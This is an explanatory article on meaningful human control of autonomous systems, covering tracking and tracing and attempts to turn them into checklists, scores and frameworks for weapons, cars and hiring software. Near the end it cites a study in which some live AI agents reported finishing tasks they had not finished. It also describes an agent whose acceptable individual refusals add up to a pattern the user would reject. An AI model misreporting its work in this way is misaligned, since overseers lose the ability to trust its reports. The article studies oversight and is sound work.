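# Whether checklists can capture meaningful human control of AI systems

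## What is meaningful human control?

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should control autonomous systems in a way that keeps the systems responsive to moral reasons and keeps someone responsible for what the systems do. An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, such as driving a car or selecting a target, without a person directing each step. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers now also apply it to cars, hiring software and medicine. Its most developed theory, by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Since about 2018, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have tried to turn these conditions into requirements that a design team can work to and someone else can check. They disagree about how much of the moral idea such requirements can capture.

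### Origin in the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law. The paper compared two British government statements. In March 2013 a defence minister had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 the minister's own department had published a doctrine note stating that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, with no person authorising the shot, and that this would be legal provided the system had properly assessed the rules of war.

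Article 36 objected that "human control" alone rules nothing out. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a government could field a fully autonomous weapon and still claim to have kept a commitment to human control. The group wanted control over each individual attack, which it said required three things. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group presented this list as a starting point that might need additions. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control has to be more than pressing a button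 when a computer prompts it.

The 2013 paper also contains an early version of the dispute over checklists. The Ministry of Defence had discussed proportionality as a difficult problem for software testing and certification. Proportionality is the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military gain. Article 36 replied that the rule has no fixed threshold for software to find, so someone has to make a moral judgement each time. The group thought the law drew its force from people making these judgements.

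The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. By 2014 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, was warning that people had dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so one speaker might mean control over a weapon system and another control over its critical functions. More than a decade later, the phrase still has no universally accepted definition, according to a review by Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*.

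The idea of meaningful human control spread beyond weapons because the worry behind it also applied elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that traffic accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect a life as much as a military operation can. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, listed applications to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, social media moderation and hiring. In their hiring example, a program scores job candidates on video from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and neither the candidate nor the employer learns how it arrived at the score. If the program turns down a good candidate for a bad reason, it is hard to say who is responsible.

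### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named that difficulty in *The responsibility gap*. He imagined a more advanced version of Sony's robot dog, which could already learn new movements. The imagined dog adjusts its own gait, learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and injures a small child by galloping into them at home. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not have predicted it, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias argued that we can fairly blame a person only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened, and here no one did. A responsibility gap is a situation in which a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought society had to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

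Machine learning is probably not the only source of responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an automated car with a driver, a car maker, one company that supplies the digital systems and another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose data feed into it, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing agency. After an avoidable crash, each of them may have a legitimate excuse. Bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps like this long before machine learning, and a solution that addressed only the algorithm's unpredictability would leave them in place. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp (2022) replies that even if they are right, we would still want the correct person to have the kind of control that responsibility requires.

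### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their idea of meaningful human control on the control that people need over their own actions. They took their account of that control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who called it guidance control in a 1998 book. A person has guidance control over an action when the decision process that led to it (Fischer and Ravizza say "mechanism") meets two conditions.

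The mechanism has to be moderately reason-responsive. This means it can behave differently when the reasons are different, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances but not in all of them. For example, an agoraphobic may see somebody in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but stay indoors because of her phobia. We excuse her because her mechanism does not respond to a strong reason that she recognises.

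The mechanism also has to be the agent's own. She must have taken responsibility for it, which means recognising, from appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may therefore react to her morally. A brainwashed person doesn't meet this condition, because although his behaviour may respond very well to reasons, the reasons are someone else's. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does meet it, since she chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards.

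Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and applied the same two conditions to the people, the machine and the interfaces between them as a whole. A person far away in space and time, such as a designer, can therefore be in control of what a system does, while a person at the console may not be if the job consists of pushing a button by reflex when a light goes on.

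### Tracking and tracing

Reason-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition. To be under meaningful human control, a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. To say what "responsive" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which turns on what would happen if things were otherwise. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements are true of it:

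- If children were present, the system would report that they were.
- If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.

The requirement that a system track moral reasons is usually explained by comparison with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the room, and, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note, we expect it to stay where it is when only the humidity changes. A single correct reading doesn't establish either behaviour. Similarly, a weapon that tracks moral reasons holds fire when a reason to do so appears, and behaves the same when only something morally irrelevant changes.

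Tracking requires a system to respond both to the facts and to what those facts mean to the people behind it. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should then change with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can qualify and that someone will have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

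Tracing is the counterpart of ownership. Philosophers of responsibility already used the word for cases like that of the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash, but whose responsibility traces back to an earlier decision to drink. With autonomous systems the trail may lead to a different person altogether. The condition is that the design history or the use of the system includes at least one human being who

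- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. It would still fail if the weapon behaved well. Suppose the commanders happen to send it only to the open sea, where it reliably tells warships from fishing boats and attacks only when their orders and the law give reason to.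 The weapon then satisfies tracking but is still not under meaningful human control.

A system can also satisfy tracing but not tracking. One image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without a mistake. But it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracing would still hold if a farmer's automatic gun depended on this classifier and the gun's engineer had the means to discover the snow rule but had not looked, as long as she knew that people would blame her if someone's dog died. Tracking would fail despite the classifier's correct answers, because the gun would be responding to snow rather than to the kind of animal.

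A system can satisfy both conditions without being good. A commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it in an unlawful attack for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both conditions as satisfied here, because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly culpable. This fits a little awkwardly with a definition in terms of *moral* reasons. It also depends on whose reasons count, which they leave open as long as the reasons are human.

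### Proximal and distal reasons

Because a system can respond to one of a person's reasons and ignore another, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what the system does. A driver who steers her car right may also intend to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and do well at her job the next day, and all of these intentions explain the car's movement. The intention to steer is a proximal reason, which is simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. The plan to get home is more distal, and a traffic law or a social value is more distal still. The scale only orders reasons, so the wish to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater is still the most proximal reason even though the instruction takes some 14 minutes to arrive. Different people also tend to supply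 reasons from different parts of the scale, with drivers near the proximal end and governments, through their laws, near the distal end.

The distinction affects whether a Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 counts as having been under control. The Model S was running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when it hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. US crash investigators at the NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that, judged by proximal reasons alone, the car was under control, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention. It did not detect the lorry. It also could not recognise that the driver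 was in no state to step in, so it could not respond by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Tracing was doubtful too, because the driver may have had little idea of his own limits in supervising a car whose maker called the feature "autopilot".

From this they conclude that better automation can mean more meaningful human control, if it makes the system respond to more of the reasons that matter. They sketch a rule that an engineer could program, at least with imaginary technology, in which the car follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a tired man wants to drive past a wreck on his way home. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan. They do not insist on this policy, and say that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons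 should take priority. Veluwenkamp has a more basic objection, that intentions and plans are not strictly reasons at all.

### From conditions to requirements

Even with the scale, an engineer who wants to satisfy the tracking condition has to know whose reasons count, which of their reasons count, and how responsive the system must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this and add that the answers depend on the setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Tracing also raises practical questions, such as whether the system itself should detect if its operator understands it, or whether a protocol that says who may operate it is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raised this question among others, wrote that designers and engineers still lacked clear requirements, and proposed four design properties to address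 this.

Those who write such requirements argue that tracking and tracing will have no practical effect until someone breaks them down into items that engineers can build and others can check. Critics reply that the items leave out the morally important judgements, so a system could pass every item without anyone being in meaningful control of it.

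## How have tracking and tracing been turned into design requirements?

The four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed are as follows:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, meaning a stated set of situations in which it is both able and morally permitted to operate, and the AI stays within it.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the system, its context and each other.
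3. The relevant people have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Thirteen researchers at Delft, with backgrounds in engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design, developed the four properties through structured discussion. They used a scheme from design theory for cases in which a designer knows what value to achieve (here, meaningful human control) and by what principle (tracking and tracing), but not what to build. They brainstormed solutions, grouped them into themes and condensed the themes into the properties. Van den Hoven was one of the thirteen and Santoni de Sio commented on a draft, so the properties probably stay close to what the two philosophers intended. But the group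 did not build a system with the properties or compare it with one that lacked them. Their two running examples, an automated car and a hiring program, are scenarios that illustrate what the properties would involve.

### What each property demands

The moral operational design domain extends a concept from the car industry. Engineers design an automated driving system to work under certain conditions, such as particular types of road, weather and traffic, which they call its operational design domain. Outside the domain, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that this mostly describes what a system can do, and they want designers to state what it ought to do as well. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but ought to use it only on nails. For an automated car, the relevant moral reasons could include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys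 and giving older people more independence.

Designers would write the domain by modelling the environment, reviewing earlier cases, and holding interviews and workshops, and would then have to keep the AI inside it. For physical limits, they can borrow from aviation. Geofencing keeps a drone out of a marked area, and envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take the aircraft outside its operating limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. Designers might set probabilistic guarantees on outcomes, but these may not hold in real use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also expect the moral boundary to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and nobody can put numbers on much of what matters. They therefore want people, not the AI, to decide when the system should depart from its stated domain. They write that judging whether an AI has stayed inside requires deliberation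 in context and is "not a binary check". This property mainly serves tracking, because it ties the system's behaviour to what people consider morally appropriate. It also helps with tracing, since a written domain makes users and designers more aware of their responsibilities.

Compatible representations also support tracking. A representation is a mental model, or the software equivalent, of the task, the division of roles, the surroundings and the other party's abilities and limits. If a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. The representations must also include the moral reasons from the stated domain, and both sides must be able to update them when those reasons change. Designers have to decide how much detail is enough. A car might need to represent only a pedestrian's position and direction, or also their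 height, age and intentions.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend co-active design, a method for specifying what a person and a machine must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they need to communicate and when. For the machine's side, they mention inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a person's goals from their behaviour. They doubt that this is enough by itself, because people systematically depart from the rationality the method assumes.

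The requirement for ability and authority aims to stop people from becoming scapegoats for a system they could not control. It borrows a principle from research on human-machine systems, that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority and their authority should not exceed their ability. Ability includes tools and time as well as skill, so a driver has too little ability in a car that has no steering wheel or gives its first warning at the last second. Formal authority doesn't help a driver who has stopped paying attention, or whose skills have faded because the car does nearly all the driving.

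Designers can use human factors research to find out what people can realistically do. They can also check whether conditions have drifted from the AI's training data, and have the system enter a fallback state or regain the driver's attention when necessary. Another option is shared control, in which the person and the AI act on the task together instead of handing it back and forth. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not assign this property to either tracking or tracing. It seems to serve tracking because a person who can overrule the system can make it respond to a reason it missed, and tracing because someone who could not have intervened is a poor candidate for responsibility.

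Tracing is supported by explicit links between human decisions and the AI system's actions, and these have to run in two directions. The forward link means that anyone who makes a decision with moral implications during design, deployment or use is aware at the time that they are responsible for it, even if the AI carries it out. The backward link means that someone can readily identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions. The main method is to log and report every relevant human decision. Designers can also draw up a value hierarchy, which breaks a broad value down into properties the system should have and then into design requirements, to show which value each design choice serves.

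Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these links may require more than the original tracing condition did. Tracing needed only one suitable person, whereas the fourth property requires moral understanding from everyone who makes a morally significant decision, and a record connecting those decisions to outcomes. They accept the stricter requirement so that other people can inspect the tracing. This is difficult in a large project because many people and interacting technologies contribute to each outcome.

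### The hiring program, item by item

The hiring program described earlier scores video interviews for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The developers trained it on interviews with current employees and on those employees' annual performance reviews. The employer chooses a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go through to the next round. The employer wants to save money on screening staff and build a more diverse workforce, and it considers the software less prone to discriminate than people are.

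Suppose a compliance officer has to turn the four properties into yes-or-no questions. The middle column of the table gives some plausible illustrations, not published items. The right-hand column applies the full property to the same case.

| Property | Possible checklist item | What the property requires here |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Has the company documented which vacancies it may use the program for? | A domain that covers candidates' moral reasons as well as the employer's, and people who keep judging whether the program is acceptable in a given case at all |
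| Compatible representations | Have recruiters had training on what the scores mean? | Candidates, employer and program all work with the same job-specific meaning of competence |
| Ability and authority | Does a manager make the final hiring decision? | A manager who engages with the assessment in substance and receives it in time to act on it, and candidates who get feedback |
| Explicit links | Does the company log every score and name a responsible person? | People who are aware of their responsibility when they choose the training data or set the pass mark, and a path from any rejection back to those decisions |

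The employer could truthfully answer yes to all four questions while nobody in the company knows why the program rejected a particular candidate. The document about vacancies might ignore candidates' interest in controlling how they present themselves, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count among the moral reasons on the applicants' side. Recruiters might learn in training that 80 is a high score for creativity without learning what the program counts as creativity, which is whatever went along with good reviews among existing staff. (That is also an odd basis for hiring a more diverse workforce.)

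The item about the manager is the clearest failure, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss this very case. They write that final authority over hiring is not enough if the manager merely signs off on the program's recommendations. In their scenario the manager may also never look at anyone below the pass mark, so the final decision would cover only the people the program let through. The logging item does better, because a log can show who set the pass mark and when, which is much of the backward link. But a log cannot establish the forward link, which depends on what that person understood at the time.

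A more careful officer would write better items, such as one asking the manager to explain three recent rejections, which would reveal a manager who only signs off. But better items would not show whether the stated domain is morally right, or whether the people who wrote it took the candidates' views seriously.

### How much is enough

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that is "completely missing" one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four might still not be fully under it. Each property is also a matter of degree and has several dimensions. A list of yes/no items could therefore justify rejecting a system that wholly lacks a property, but it could not justify certifying a system as under meaningful human control. The group bases the claim of necessity on its own reasoning, not on a study of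 systems that had or lacked the properties.

They argue that improving a system on any of the properties will improve tracking or tracing, and so lead to more meaningful human control. But they give no general threshold for how much of each property is enough. They write that deciding this would generally require "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis", and the metrics and methods depend on the system and its setting.

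Other researchers also treat control as a matter of degree. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) write that meaningful human control is "not a binary concept" and can vary with the context and with the competence of the people and machines available. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

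### Scores, questions and steps

If control comes in degrees, a score suits it better than a tick. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, present a way to score the tracing condition, which Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues had devised in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020). They call it an evaluation cascade. Assessors consider everyone who might be in control of a vehicle and rate them on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four aspects:

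- exertion of operational control over the vehicle;
- involvement of a human being;
- ability to understand and use the system;
- ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessors take the highest score any person achieved. They then work down the list, keeping the lowest score so far, so a strong result further down cannot make up for a weak one higher up. If $s_{i,k}$ is person $i$'s score on aspect $k$, the final score is $\min_k \max_i s_{i,k}$, the lowest of the four best scores.

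Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores for a car that either a person or an automated system can drive. It scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 each for understanding of the system and understanding of moral responsibility, so its final score was 2 out of 5. It is relatively easy to establish who is operating a car, but the two low scores were for the aspects that correspond to the tracing condition itself. This is consistent with a focus group in which 11 Dutch driving examiners thought that no one is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand their cars' automated features.

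The number is less objective than it looks, since it starts from subjective ratings, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not set a pass mark. The rule for combining the ratings, at least as they describe it, can also give full marks to a system that fails the tracing condition. In the earlier case of the weapon whose programmers and commanders each met only half of that condition, the programmers might score 5 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, and the commanders 1 and 5. If the weapon gets full marks on the other two aspects, the best score on every aspect is 5, so the weapon gets 5 out of 5. Assessors could avoid this by taking the lower of each person's two scores before choosing the best person, which would give 1.

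The cascade covers only tracing. For tracking, Santoni de Sio and colleagues rely on the scale of proximal and distal reasons, which helps a designer identify whose reasons bear on a system's behaviour but not decide whose should. They regard that choice as a societal process that nobody can or should standardise once and for all. They describe one attempt to express tracking in equations, for a simulated car that learns to overtake a cyclist safely and still arrive on time. The equations covered only the variables needed for that case. Society's values and their influence on acceptable risk were described only conceptually, because expressing them mathematically would have been a massive undertaking.

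A design team that follows Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gets questions instead of a score. Calvert derived nine principles from the literature on defence, driving and healthcare and from neighbouring ideas such as contestable AI, which means designing AI so that people can challenge its decisions. The principles are:

- distinguish people close to the system's operation from distant ones, such as designers and regulators;
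- satisfy tracing;
- satisfy tracking;
- consider the whole system, including its institutions;
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- keep updating the technology and the people;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear who does what when a person and a machine share control;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure is not catastrophic.

Calvert groups these under five headings, each with prompting questions. The headings are the parts of the system, nearby control, distant control, tracing and tracking. The team works through the questions and draws a diagram of everyone who can influence the technology, from the user to society at large. Under tracing, for instance, the team asks how people can and do exert control, and how to assess their knowledge and ability. The exercise could reveal a distant participant whom a team would otherwise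 overlook.

Two of the nine principles are tracing and tracking themselves, so for those two the team still has the conditions it was trying to make concrete. Calvert admits that tracking is "more difficult to capture", because someone still has to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. Calvert nevertheless writes that the framework lays the foundation for doing this easily in practice, which seems optimistic because choosing the reasons is most of the difficulty. If a team ticked off the five headings, that would show only that it had considered each one. Calvert warns against using the framework that way and calls it "guidance rather than a process to be blindly followed".

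The translation that would be easiest to use as a checklist comes from the law of weapons. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, collected what governments, campaign groups, international organisations and academics had said meaningful human control requires, in texts from 2013 to 2021, and merged their lists into five elements. The elements follow the order in which armed forces plan and carry out an attack, and most of them fall to one person, the commander who decides to deploy the weapon:

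1. *Awareness.* The commander understands the weapon, the place where it will operate and how the two will interact.
2. *Weaponeering.* The commander decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. *Context control.* The commander limits what the weapon may attack, where it may go and for how long.
4. *Prediction.* The commander can foresee the likely results.
5. *Accountability.* Others can fairly hold the commander responsible for what happens.

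Kwik presents the framework as a concrete list of actions that commanders can take, though it does not set out if-then rules of the kind some other writers on weapons have proposed. A checklist could reasonably include awareness, weaponeering and context control. Separate boxes for prediction and accountability would add nothing, because Kwik treats them as goals that a commander reaches by getting the other elements right.

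Even for the elements that a commander can act on, separate yes/no items would miss trade-offs between them. Kwik argues that a commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate by restricting it more tightly, for example to a small area for a short time. Kwik also cites an argument that an AI can be so opaque that no lawful use is possible, so the trade-off has a limit. Kwik does not say where that limit is, how transparent a weapon must be, or how much intelligence about the target area a commander needs.

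Under context control, Kwik's framework includes a continuous link through which an operator can supervise the weapon and intervene, but Kwik marks this item as disputed. Some of the sources consider the link indispensable, while others, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, deny that it is strictly required.

Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for focusing on a single person near the weapon and leaving out designers, governments and society. Kwik chose this focus to match the military targeting process, but it makes the framework narrower than tracing, which can lead back to a designer.

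The framework also has no element that corresponds directly to tracking. Prediction comes closest, but a weapon can be predictable without responding to moral reasons. A landmine reliably explodes under anyone who steps on it. Kwik expects the commander to foresee this and refuse to use such a weapon where civilians might walk. But after launch, moral reasons can affect what a weapon does only through the limits already set or through an operator who still has a link to it.

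## What moral content could the requirements leave out?

A weapon can satisfy Kwik's framework even if it stops responding to moral reasons once the commander has launched it. Philosophers have given several reasons to expect such omissions. Some of their arguments are specifically about checklists, and a better checklist would largely answer them. Others apply to any written requirement, or challenge the hope that human control can provide everything people want from it.

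### What an inspector sees on one day

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different. An inspector with a checklist sees that on a particular day a document existed, a sensor worked or the system gave an acceptable answer. None of these observations establishes what the system would have done if a child had been standing at the target.

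The husky classifier could have passed an inspection of this kind. So could the program in a well-known story that Schwarz retells in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, though the story has circulated in several versions and may be partly legend. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks among trees. It did well on further photographs by the same team, so the team could truthfully have ticked a box for testing it on photographs it had never seen. It then failed outside the laboratory because the team had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

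But a checklist item can also require an experiment. A tester could photograph the tanks in sunshine, or give the hiring program the same interview twice with only the candidate's accent changed. The results would be the right kind of evidence for a claim about what would happen, and the theory does not require a perfect score.

The tester still has to think of the thing to vary. The tank researchers would have had to suspect the weather, and nobody can list in advance every irrelevant feature that a network might pick up. So the objection is strong against items that record whether something exists, and fairly weak against items that demand a test. (Whether researchers can run such tests well on real systems is an empirical question.)

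### Tracking the wrong reasons

Even a good test is no use if the tester varies the wrong reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that researchers who tried to make tracking concrete have mostly chosen the wrong kind of reason. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, which on one influential view is a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anybody notices it. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also get the facts right and still be wrong about what those facts count in favour of.

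Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists of things like intentions and plans, and Calvert and colleagues used "reasons" in a 2018 paper for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. Veluwenkamp objects that this breaks with the theory of responsibility that the framework came from. According to theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, a drug addict with irresistible cravings lacks control. Yet she does act on a motivating reason, because she wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it. She cannot respond to the fact that her life would go better if she stopped. Control in this tradition therefore has to mean responsiveness to normative reasons, and meaningful human control has to mean the same if it is to draw support from the tradition.

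This matters for requirements because software can follow a stored preference perfectly. Suppose the employer in the hiring example believes that a steady voice shows that a worker is conscientious, and the program favours steady voices. The employer could change the program if it changed its mind, so the program would pass any test of responsiveness to the employer's wishes. But if a steady voice has nothing to do with good work, no fact counts in favour of rejecting a candidate who stammers, and the program would be tracking the employer's mistake. Moving from proximal to distal reasons would not help, since people can be mistaken about their long-term plans too.

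Some philosophers hold that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations, so the stored preference might seem to count as a reason after all. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so a system that tracked actual motivations would still track the wrong thing. A philosopher could hold that reasons depend on actual motivations, but would then have to accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to become better.

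A more practical worry is that a system tracking only normative reasons would overrule people too readily. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a passenger who orders a self-driving car to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. It seems sensible for the car to refuse, but it is much less clear that it should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, even if he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The moral operational design domain could address both cases with a written requirement that the car stay off lawns and ignore passengers' reasons for choosing a destination. The designers would be leaving out something morally relevant on purpose, so an omission is not always a defect.

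Kozlovski mainly argues that even the right reasons often fail to settle what to do. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. An officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages may likewise have several defensible responses and no further information that would show which is best. A designer could give every reason a numerical weight and calculate an answer, but this would require a common unit that may not exist. Kozlovski reads Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale as leaning towards this approach, though the published scale only puts reasons in order. He also finds that Veluwenkamp's proposal and the moral operational design domain narrow down the reasons that count without specifying what the system should do when the remaining reasons leave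 the choice open.

An item such as "the system responds appropriately to the relevant reasons" then has no single right answer to check against. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research but mentions two candidates. Designers could pick one of several legitimate ways to make a vague standard precise. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes, a person could commit to one option and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. Chang's proposal suggests that in these cases a checklist should require a person to choose, without specifying the choice.

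### Whose reasons?

Normative reasons create a further difficulty, which Veluwenkamp raises himself. Supporters of the framework expect tracking to help show who is responsible, because the people whose reasons a system follows seem to be the people in control of it. But on many moral theories, reasons do not belong to anyone in particular. Under classical utilitarianism, for example, if braking would produce more happiness, the operator and the designer have the same reason to want the car to brake. Knowing that the car tracks the right reasons therefore does not show who is responsible.

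Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters could reject moral theories of this kind, but that is a lot to give up because many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to individuals, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. He prefers the third option, which is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. On that view, evidence about tracking can never make up for missing evidence about tracing.

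Baum and colleagues offer another answer, arguing that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. A professor has a duty to supervise her own students, whatever duties other people may have towards them, so a system that acts for her can track reasons that are hers. They accept that their account therefore only covers cases where someone has a definite role.

### Acceptable actions that add up badly

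Baum and colleagues wrote about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission at each one. Their main example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. It has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, long after journalists and collaborators have made their appointments, so over a week the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students. The professor cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

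In the theory's terms, the agent tracks the professor's proximal reasons but fails to track a distal one. An inspector who checked each refusal separately would find nothing wrong. The same failure occurs when the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a good reason to see it, and the confidential work circulates more widely than the professor would allow.

Baum and colleagues still propose a written specification, which they call a normative agenda. Before the agent starts work, the professor writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must hand over to her. Afterwards she reads the record for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda. They ask for an "articulated" specification rather than a complete one, meaning that it states what she can state now and leaves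 room for correction.

This seems the right response to the example, though it depends on someone revising the list. An item on the share of refusals that go to students would reveal the problem, but the professor may only discover that she needs such an item by looking at a bad week.

They also reject a closed list of rules, even one that gives the right result in each case, because one consideration can cancel another. The professor's role lets the agent decline unsolicited press requests, until one comes from an old collaborator writing as a journalist. They write that no fuller version of the original permission could have covered this exception in advance. That claim is too strong for a single exception, which anybody could add once they had thought of it, but it is more plausible for all the exceptions together.

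### Certificates and logs

A training certificate shows that a person completed a course, and a log shows what somebody did and when. Both are only evidence of the understanding that tracing requires. An agent's log of its own work may not even be good evidence of what happened. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents in which some reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed that they had not.

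It is also unclear what a certificate should certify. Kozlovski asks whether a person must know how the system usually behaves or have expert knowledge of its inner workings. He thinks the framework is deliberately vague about this so that it can fit different settings.

Kozlovski discusses the case of Herbert, a personnel executive whose company introduces a program that recommends which applicants to reject. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, so Herbert reasonably believes that it has no such bias. It gives no explanations for its recommendations. When it recommends rejecting an applicant called April, he rejects her. Kozlovski considers three senses in which Herbert might be responsible for the discrimination. It is hard to blame him, because he could not have known what he was doing. He cannot explain the decision, because he does not know the program's grounds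 for it. And the decision does not reflect his values. The accreditation does not prove that Herbert understands the program, and it also helps to excuse him, because it makes his ignorance reasonable.

Tracing might still succeed in this case, since it needs only one suitable person, who could work for the software company or the accrediting body. But an inspector who visited only Herbert's company would find an accredited program and a human making the final decision, and might not look further.

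Requiring a system to give a reason for each recommendation has limited value, because the system can comply without explaining why it rejected the alternatives. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a meal-planning program recommends a banana for dessert because bananas are creamy. That is a reason for choosing the banana, but it doesn't explain why the program passed over the pear, which is sweet. This gap matters more when a program recommends patient A over patient B for an organ. If other facts favoured B, a doctor who can cite only a fact in A's favour can't explain the choice to B's family.

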